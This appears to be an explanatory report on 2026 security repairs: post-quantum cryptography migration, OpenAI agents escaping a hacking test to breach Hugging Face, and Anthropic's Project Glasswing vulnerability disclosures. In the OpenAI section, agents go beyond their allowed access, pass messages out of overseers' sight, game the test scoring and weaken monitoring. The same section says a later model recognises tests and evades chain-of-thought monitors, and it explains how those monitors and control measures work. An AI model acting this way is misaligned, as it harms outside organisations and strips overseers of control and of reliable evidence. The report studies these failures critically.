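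If *N* = 15 and *a* = 7, dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so *r* is 4. Since 7² is 49, the two numbers are 48 and 50. The first shares the factor 3 with 15, and the second shares 5. With the numbers used in RSA, *r* is far too large for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can work on many powers at once in a way that makes the wrong values of *r* largely cancel out.

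No existing quantum computer is nearly large enough to break RSA encryption, but estimates of the size needed have been falling. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that breaking a common size of RSA key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 Gidney estimated that it would take fewer than a million.

NIST formally asked for replacements in December 2016, 22 years after Shor's result. It chose four algorithms in 2022 and published the first three standards in August 2024, according to FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks*. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a key, and ML-DSA produces signatures. Both are based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The third standard, SLH-DSA, uses different mathematics and is a backup for signatures.

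The contest took eight years, but it exposed some bad candidates. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a method that had reached the fourth round, in about an hour on a single processor core. Google and Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of web traffic, had tried SIKE on real connections in 2019. They had paired it with an elliptic-curve method, so an attacker would have needed to break both. This kind of pairing, called a hybrid, lets people adopt a new method early without relying on it completely.

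The official deadlines for replacing today's encryption run from 2028 to 2035. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 on the transition. A budget office memo from the same month requires US agencies to change how their most important systems agree on keys by the end of 2030 and how they create digital signatures by the end of 2031, with the rest to follow by 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* reports that Britain wants organisations to have a plan by 2028, move their highest-priority systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. In October 2026 NIST decided to deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026).

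### Mosca's inequality

Whether those dates are early enough depends on how long the data must stay secret. An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and read it once an attack exists, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The US National Security Agency (NSA) says that adversaries are already doing this. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, put the problem as an inequality. There is trouble if

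x + y > z

where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration will take, and z the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. The last message sent under the old system goes out in year y and must stay secret until year x + y. If the attack arrives before then, the attacker can read it while it still matters.

The table calculates this from the end of 2026. Most forecasts of z are guesses. The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* reports that the industry does not expect widespread quantum computers before 2035, though the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says some people expect one within a few years. The examples therefore use both 2035 and 2030.

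| Data and migration | x | y | z | x + y | Traffic at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business plans, migration done by 2030 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 7 | None |
| Business plans, migration done by 2035 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 12 | End of 2032 to end of 2035 |
| Business plans, attack arrives in 2030 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 | End of 2027 to end of 2030 |
| Medical records, migration done by 2030 | 25 | 4 | 9 | 29 | End of 2010 to end of 2030 |
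| Medical records, migration done by 2027 | 25 | 1 | 9 | 26 | End of 2010 to end of 2027 |

For the medical records, x alone is larger than z, so no migration can be fast enough. Moving three years sooner protects three more years of traffic but not recordings that already exist. In terms of the timing condition, the need for secrecy makes the deadline x years earlier, because the harm becomes irreversible when someone copies the data. A forger has to break a signature method while people still accept it, so for signatures x is close to zero, and engineers could reasonably leave them until later.

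The inequality treats z as a single date known in advance. In practice, an attack may at first be so expensive that only a few governments can use it, and they would have to choose which recordings to decrypt. The inequality also assumes that z depends mainly on progress in building quantum computers, an assumption that became doubtful in 2026.

### AI changes the schedule

The first warning came in July, when researchers at Anthropic used the company's Claude Mythos Preview model to weaken HAWK, a signature method that NIST was considering and nobody had yet deployed (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. The model also improved an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used fast cipher. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that the model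 developed that attack in about a week, and that two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems much faster than earlier methods when the lattices are very large. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had shown the results to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers.

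CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. The speed-up appears as the size of each structured component of the lattice grows. The NIST standards keep that size fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding more components, which greatly increases the computation the new attack needs. Breaking even their weakest versions this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. CIRG also noted that Anthropic had found no better attack for ordinary computers, and that other results in the papers strengthen the case for lattices without this special structure.

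The panel still expects people to improve the attack. It advised organisations to continue the migration, choose the highest security level they can support and use hybrids. It also urged NIST to standardise methods based on more varied mathematics. This is close to David Collingridge's advice to keep several options open and make mistakes easy to correct.

A more serious warning followed two days later, on 2 December, when the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. Their joint statement described no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their migration at once (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The two messages are compatible, since an attack that few can afford today may still endanger recordings that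 must stay secret for decades. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed the next day that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers. He declined to name the algorithms or say whether the attack needs a quantum computer (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

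Cryptographers have tried to work out the answer from the NSA's guidance. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) points out that the NSA tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, which singles out the very common 256-bit curves. The NSA accepts RSA and one of the larger curves as stopgaps. He infers that someone has found a way to break or seriously weaken the 256-bit curves with ordinary computers. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA already preferred the same alternatives in its earlier guidance. Google's response fits Valsorda's reading somewhat better, though it could reflect caution alone. Its Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use P-256, one of the 256-bit curves, from 15 March 2027, according to IT-Administrator's *Cloudflare und Chrome drücken beim Quantenschutz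 aufs Gas* (2026).

On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in the post-quantum standards and asked organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition. It also promised an earlier schedule for retiring the old methods but gave no new dates (Biometric Update, *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*). Britain kept its timetable, which Whitehouse said was sufficient but under review (CNA, *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*). Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for a full transition from 2029 to 2027.

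A faster migration has risks too. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, fears something like the year 2000 bug repairs without the years of planning and testing, and warns that hurried changes can take down important systems. He also says official secrecy makes panic more likely. Publishing the details would let engineers repair the most exposed systems first, but would also help attackers target everyone who had not yet migrated. Early publication would put the owners of old equipment at the greatest risk.

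### How far the two repairs have got

| Quantity | Signed route records (RPKI) | Post-quantum encryption |
|---|---|---|
| D, noticing | Almost none for specialists; 8 years from BGP to the outage of 1997 | None for quantum attacks, which Shor foresaw in 1994; unknown for the findings of 2026 |
| A, agreeing | About 9 years, from 1997 to the working group of 2006 | 22 years, from 1994 to NIST's call in 2016 |
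| B, building | About 5 years, to the first certificates in 2011 | Nearly 8 years, to the standards of August 2024 |
| S, spreading | Unfinished; 13 years to reach half of routes | Unfinished; 11 years under the plans for 2035, probably less after December 2026 |
| H, time available | No fixed limit so far, since networks usually withdraw false routes within hours | Unknown; already over for some recorded traffic |

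Slow progress on routing security has been tolerable, much as it was with steam boilers, because each failure is visible and service returns once someone removes the false route. But when encryption fails, nobody can take back a secret that an adversary has read.

The new encryption has nevertheless spread much faster than RPKI where a few companies control both ends of a connection. In March 2024 it protected nearly 2 per cent of connections to Cloudflare. By December 2026 it protected 73 per cent of those made by people using browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*. Browser makers had switched it on in routine updates without most users noticing. But only 18 per cent of origin servers, the machines where website owners keep their sites, supported it. Support may be lower still in aviation, healthcare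 and industrial control, where equipment is used for a long time and changes need careful testing.

The early start helped in December 2026, although a different danger had prompted it. Tested replacements were ready, and browsers were already using one of them. If NIST had waited for the AI discoveries before asking for candidates, and had then needed the same eight years, the first standards would have arrived in 2034.

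## OpenAI's repairs after its agents broke out of a test in 2026

Unlike the engineers repairing internet routing, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, could fix its models without anyone else's consent. In July 2026, its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using software tools, escaped the company's test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI learned about a week later that its own agents were responsible. It stopped the tests within about a day and rebuilt its safeguards over the next six weeks, but another agent got out on 20 September.

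### The breakout

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can break into software. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the protections it builds into its public products. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can now use, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage. The test environment was meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they exploited unknown flaws in its software, reached the internet and left messages for each other.

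At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study AI risks, examined the events of 7 to 13 July. They found that 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages, and that 700 of the agents went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Of the tasks in the agents' messages, 93 per cent came from those 198. According to METR and Redwood, the agents had already found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so they could get it to accept those answers as genuine. The intrusion gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version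 of the scoring did not check how an agent had reached its answer.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They also downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for one of its security monitoring tools.

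Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert inside OpenAI flagged unusual activity, and a day later its investigators found that the intruders were their own agents. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

The agents first messaged each other on 12 May, during training, and first used the internet without authorisation on 26 May. A team at OpenAI saw examples of both that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents overloaded the service they were misusing, and it failed. The security team rebuilt it, which cleared out the messages. The people in charge of the repair had not known about the messages, and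 they did not correct the behaviour that had caused the failure. On 8 July, the day the rebuilding ended, the agents got back onto the internet and began leaving messages again.

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Stopping the evaluation would have taken only hours, so OpenAI had enough time to prevent the intrusion. It has conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Like the machine owner in Wiener's 1960 article, OpenAI was able to turn the system off but did not know when to do so.

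OpenAI's investigators also found a cause in the models' training. During one training run, agents increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings when their normal tools failed, and some received a reward for work they had completed by cheating. Stronger containment would not remove that tendency, so OpenAI had to change the models too.

### What OpenAI stopped and rebuilt

OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research work that could execute code or reach the internet, then let each kind of work resume as it became safe. It also deactivated and encrypted the research model, according to OpenAI (2026). In late July it began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) on its latest models meant for release, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused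 any AI development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", because it was also worried about what its next model, Astra, could do.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the main repairs. The company moved risky work into more isolated environments and designed the network so that a single failure would not give the agents internet access. It also had other AI systems monitor the agents' actions and chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task, with the aim of alerting staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also started training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible,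 and to distrust instructions from other agents.

Many of these safeguards existed before July. OpenAI had monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations from which the agents escaped. In later tests, a model was more than 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems when it ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public product. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too favorable, because the investigators had used what they learned from the incident to improve the monitoring. OpenAI could build the fix quickly partly because it was extending existing safeguards to work it had left unprotected.

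The company says the work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but has not said how much it cost. Reinforcement learning on its latest models stopped for two weeks. The largest run restarted on 28 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents. Ongoing monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being watched.

### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

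On 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The level comes from the Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for dangerous capabilities that the company first published in December 2023. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

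Under the framework, OpenAI had committed to pause development at the Critical level while it worked out further safeguards. This "if-then" commitment shortened the stage of agreeing on what to do. OpenAI's staff concluded one evening that they could not rule out the Critical level, and by the next day the company was pausing any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. Smaller-scale work continued under the new controls.

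OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. In expert tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first warning about it. Some cybersecurity customers got it first, followed by other paying customers, but users on the free and cheapest plans did not get access (The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*). The general version reviews code for weaknesses but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a demonstration attack (The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*). At first, only a small group of testers could use its full hacking abilities. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security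 work.

### The simulated test

OpenAI's best evidence that the repairs had changed its models came from a simulation of the July incident. Researchers took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second copy of the answer in the surrounding systems, which the model had no permission to enter. They ran the test without the protections used in OpenAI's public products. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to enter the forbidden systems in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never tried. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 55.4 per cent for Sol and its launch announcement gives 48 per cent, but Astra's figure is zero in all three sources.

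The difference between the models is too large to be chance. OpenAI says it trained Astra only against cheating in general, not on copies of this test, which suggests that the training carried over to a new situation. OpenAI also ran a broader simulation in which both models continued 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73.

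However, a score of zero can hide a real risk, as can decades without nuclear war. A model that makes a forbidden attempt in 0.3 per cent of runs still has about a 5 per cent chance of making none in a thousand runs. At that rate, 1,200 agents, the number that METR and Redwood counted in July, would make three or four attempts on average. One may be enough, because in July hundreds of agents were using a single agent's discovery within hours.

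Astra also did worse in a different simulation. The UK's AI Security Institute gave it hard hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the July incident, told readers not to be reassured when specific failures fall to almost zero. According to Transformer, he compared this to "whack-a-mole" because the underlying tendency may remain.

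Astra may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that references to being tested appeared in the model's reasoning in 41 per cent of samples at one high setting and 51 per cent at the highest. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. The same doubt applies to the British result, since Astra may attack only targets it correctly identifies as simulated. But the institute noted that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

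The new chain-of-thought monitoring, a central part of OpenAI's August repairs, has a related weakness. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* reported that OpenAI officials acknowledged open questions about how well such monitoring works. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra, the first model released after those repairs, is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra puts less incriminating information in its chain of thought and has more control over what it writes there, which makes the monitoring less reliable. In some tests, it evaded the monitors when researchers told it to.

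### The second escape

On 20 September a research model working on an information-search task found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI again halted training and other work with its most capable models. Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the August repairs had been insufficient.

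This time OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October with stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. The company judged its protections good enough to restart training but admitted that future models might find other gaps (Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026)).

OpenAI was also still finding out what its agents had done before the July repairs. In June an agent had bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't hear about it until September. Agents had also leaked private images from ChatGPT users. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*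 (2026). That month METR and Redwood reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal monitoring earlier in the year, but they had not verified whether these had been fixed. OpenAI also disclosed recent cases of agents weakening its safety monitoring.

### Two readings of the repair

The table counts both escapes from an agent's first known unauthorised use of the internet.

| Quantity | July breakout | September escape |
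|---|---|---|
| D, noticing | 54 days, from 26 May to the alert of 19 July | At most 15 minutes |
| A, agreeing | About a day to begin stopping the tests | About two and a half hours to stop the run |
| B, building | More than 5 weeks, until the largest run restarted on 28 August | 11 days, until training resumed on 1 October |
| S, spreading | Mostly within B, as OpenAI moved its work to the new environments; some small runs were still waiting on 1 September | Within the same 11 days |
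| H, time available | 46 days before the agents ran code at Hugging Face; unknown for a worse disaster | Unknown; no reported damage |

On a favourable reading, OpenAI acted on the danger within weeks, while Congress took decades to act on steam boilers. OpenAI stopped valuable work, published an unflattering account and let outsiders study the records of more than a thousand agents. It could act this fast because the models ran on its own computers and it needed nobody's agreement. The best evidence of improvement is that the time taken to notice an escape fell from weeks to minutes.

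But the repair came too late for Hugging Face. D alone was eight days longer than H, so even an instant repair on 19 July could not have prevented the break-in. Hugging Face's own security team limited the damage, and the agents were only trying to pass a test. An attack on a hospital could have done irreversible harm in those eight days. The repair therefore worked for later tests and future models, and only because Hugging Face could contain the first serious accident.

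The repair also depended on one company's decisions. OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, judged whether Astra had reached it and chose when to restart training. Its rivals could make different choices. The day after OpenAI announced its pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause. Anthropic's models had also broken into three organisations during tests, and by 2 September it had disclosed a temporary pause in some of its training (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Both companies paused voluntarily, while calls grew for the whole industry to slow down.

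At Astra's launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised that the company would stop scaling up its models if its ability to monitor them fell below a certain level. He did not specify the level, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how close Astra came to it.

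## Project Glasswing: repairing software before attackers have the same AI

OpenAI's repairs covered its own models and computers. In April 2026 its rival Anthropic had begun a much larger late fix, an effort to repair other people's software before attackers get an AI model able to break into it. Anthropic had trained such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and withheld it from the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations that maintain widely used software. The model found flaws far faster than people could repair them. By November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse.

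### The plan of April 2026

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access to the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of it and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

The model could find vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can use) and write exploits (programs that use them). It found a flaw that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, and another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine.

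Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level soon, and some of them might release their models without safeguards. It wrote that defending the world's software might take years, while AI could advance substantially within months. By that estimate, nobody could repair all the software before attackers had similar AI, so the plan amounted to repairing the most important software first.

### Whether Anthropic overstated the danger

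Sceptics suspected a marketing campaign. On 11 June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were about equal, often based on an early version of Mythos Preview or on tests where both models scored close to the maximum. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

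Those tests mostly measure how well a model writes exploits. The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 large organisations, the number of vulnerabilities rated high or critical was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But these organisations had also started spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already scanned their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

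Mozilla, by contrast, found over ten times as many flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview as it had in version 148 with an older Anthropic model. However, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the change partly to better ways of steering the models and filtering their output.

If older models could already find many flaws, attackers could use them too, so the defenders' head start in finding flaws was small from the beginning. Anthropic was mainly holding back the ability to turn a flaw into a working attack.

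### From a suspected flaw to an installed repair

A repair goes through five stages:

1. Find: the model searches the code and lists suspected flaws.
2. Confirm: a person reproduces the flaw and judges how severe it is. Anthropic hired six security firms to do this.
3. Report: the firm or Anthropic checks that no fix exists and writes privately to the program's maintainers.
4. Patch: the maintainers write and release a corrected version.
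5. Install: everyone who runs the program moves to the new version.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May gave figures for the first four stages. The company had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 suspected flaws. The model rated 6,202 of them severe.

| Severe flaws in open-source code, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 6,202 |
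| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real, of those checked | 1,587 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The biggest bottlenecks are checking and patching. Reviewers had checked 28 per cent of the suspected severe flaws, and 14 per cent of the severe flaws reported had been patched. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported. Reviewers also downgraded many findings, agreeing that 1,094 of the 1,752 they checked were severe.

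This was partly because the programme was only six weeks old, and by convention maintainers get 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw. But several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and they were already dealing with large numbers of worthless bug reports written by AI. Anthropic put the average time to patch a severe flaw at two weeks, which is probably too low because an average taken so early leaves out the flaws that take longest to patch.

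### The count in November

The next table covers flaws of every severity, so its May figures are higher than those above. The May totals come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, and the November totals from Anthropic (2026).

| All severities | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
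| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, while the number without a patch grew from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Maintainers were patching around 100 flaws a month, and Anthropic was reporting more than 600. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more.

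The real backlog is smaller than this suggests. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, so some are false alarms. Maintainers may also decide that a real flaw is not worth fixing, or fix one without announcing it. But the security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, and only 1,862 of those had then been reported to maintainers. Some of the rest are duplicates, but Anthropic says many are real flaws it has not had the capacity to report.

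*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published on 9 November by VulnCheck, a vendor of information about software vulnerabilities, is much harsher. It counts 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings, only 15 more than in September, and calls this "a staggering failure". The 217 come from Anthropic's public ledger, which reveals a flaw's details only after the time allowed for private repair has run out. Anthropic's dashboard total rose by 208 over roughly the same two months, and VulnCheck had itself traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. The true number of patches is therefore probably closer to 629 than to 217. VulnCheck had already complained in September about the mismatch between the ledger and the dashboard. The complaint is fair, because outsiders can check the ledger's published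 entries but not the dashboard's totals.

The ledger marks 1,670 findings as duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so most of these are errors in Anthropic's counting. VulnCheck also misread them, as a sign that other people had found and fixed the same flaws first. Removing the duplicates brought the November total of reported flaws below October's.

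The complaint about quality is more serious. Anthropic says 94.2 per cent of the findings its security firms reviewed were real, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will not fix. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service for open-source projects that leaves more of the checking to the maintainers. By VulnCheck's count, curl had published 34 of the scanner's reports. The maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had not yet assessed the other nine. curl's volunteers therefore had to investigate at least 25 reports to find six minor flaws. Other projects will probably get more use out of the service, because few have been audited as often as curl.

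### Repairs that the ledger misses

Anthropic's ledger and dashboard are not designed to count the partners' repairs to their own products. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 alone, more than all the fixes in the public ledger. In April it fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In their first month, the partners found more than 10,000 severe vulnerabilities. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe. Anthropic's business customers also patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using one of its weaker, publicly available models.

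These organisations were faster because they were fixing their own code. Mozilla could tell its paid staff to put other work aside, whereas a volunteer who maintains a software library in the evenings has nobody to hand the reports to. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". That may be right for a well-staffed company with its own product.

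VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had used only two of the 442 vulnerabilities it traced to Anthropic, and it argues that the danger was exaggerated. But attackers would also have used few of them if the patches had arrived in time, or if attackers still lacked a comparable model.

### How a patch can help attackers

Anthropic's "patched" column counts fixes that maintainers have released, but many computers may still be running the old version, as they were when the Slammer worm struck. An attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack everyone who has not updated. AI has made delays in updating more dangerous because this work used to require scarce experts.

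Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built eight working exploits without help. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. These attacks gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Open-weight models can now do some of this too. A report of 29 October, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, describes how GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working exploits for six Firefox releases. It worked from fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. The exploits cost about $1,000 each and would have needed only one click from a victim.

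Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update late. This helps less when an AI model can work out the flaw from the fix, so releasing fixes faster also raises the risk for anyone who installs them slowly. In May, Anthropic advised shortening the time spent testing and installing patches, and using protections that do not depend on any one patch, such as a second login step and thorough logs.

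### How long attackers had to wait

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, and attackers can use it without its developer watching or blocking them. The time Glasswing has to repair software therefore depends largely on the capability lag, which is how long open-weight models take to match an ability that a closed model has reached.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert around 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI considers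 the second comparison weaker because it rests on fewer tests. In October, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the jump that closed models made in April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models with strong exploit-building skills like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

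The best support for this is a test on flaws in the Chrome browser, in which GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026)). Other measures show a wider gap. In a six-hour test reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack tasks and Anthropic's Mythos 5, which is modestly better than Mythos Preview, completed 247. The security company Irregular ran 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. But in separate tests of finding flaws, about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined drew on code the model had memorised, so such tests can overstate its skill (Help Net Security, *Open-weight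 AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026)).

GLM-5.3 thus roughly matches Mythos Preview at some kinds of attack and is probably worse at others. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger of Z.ai's freely available model, but Epoch AI's Firefox exploits are independent evidence of that danger.

### The general release in June

On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of this class of model. On 9 June, 18 days later, it released a public version, Claude Fable 5, alongside Mythos 5, the version for selected defenders. Fable 5 blocks hacking work that could serve either attack or defence, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains. Two weeks later, the US government was still debating how best to release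 the two models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

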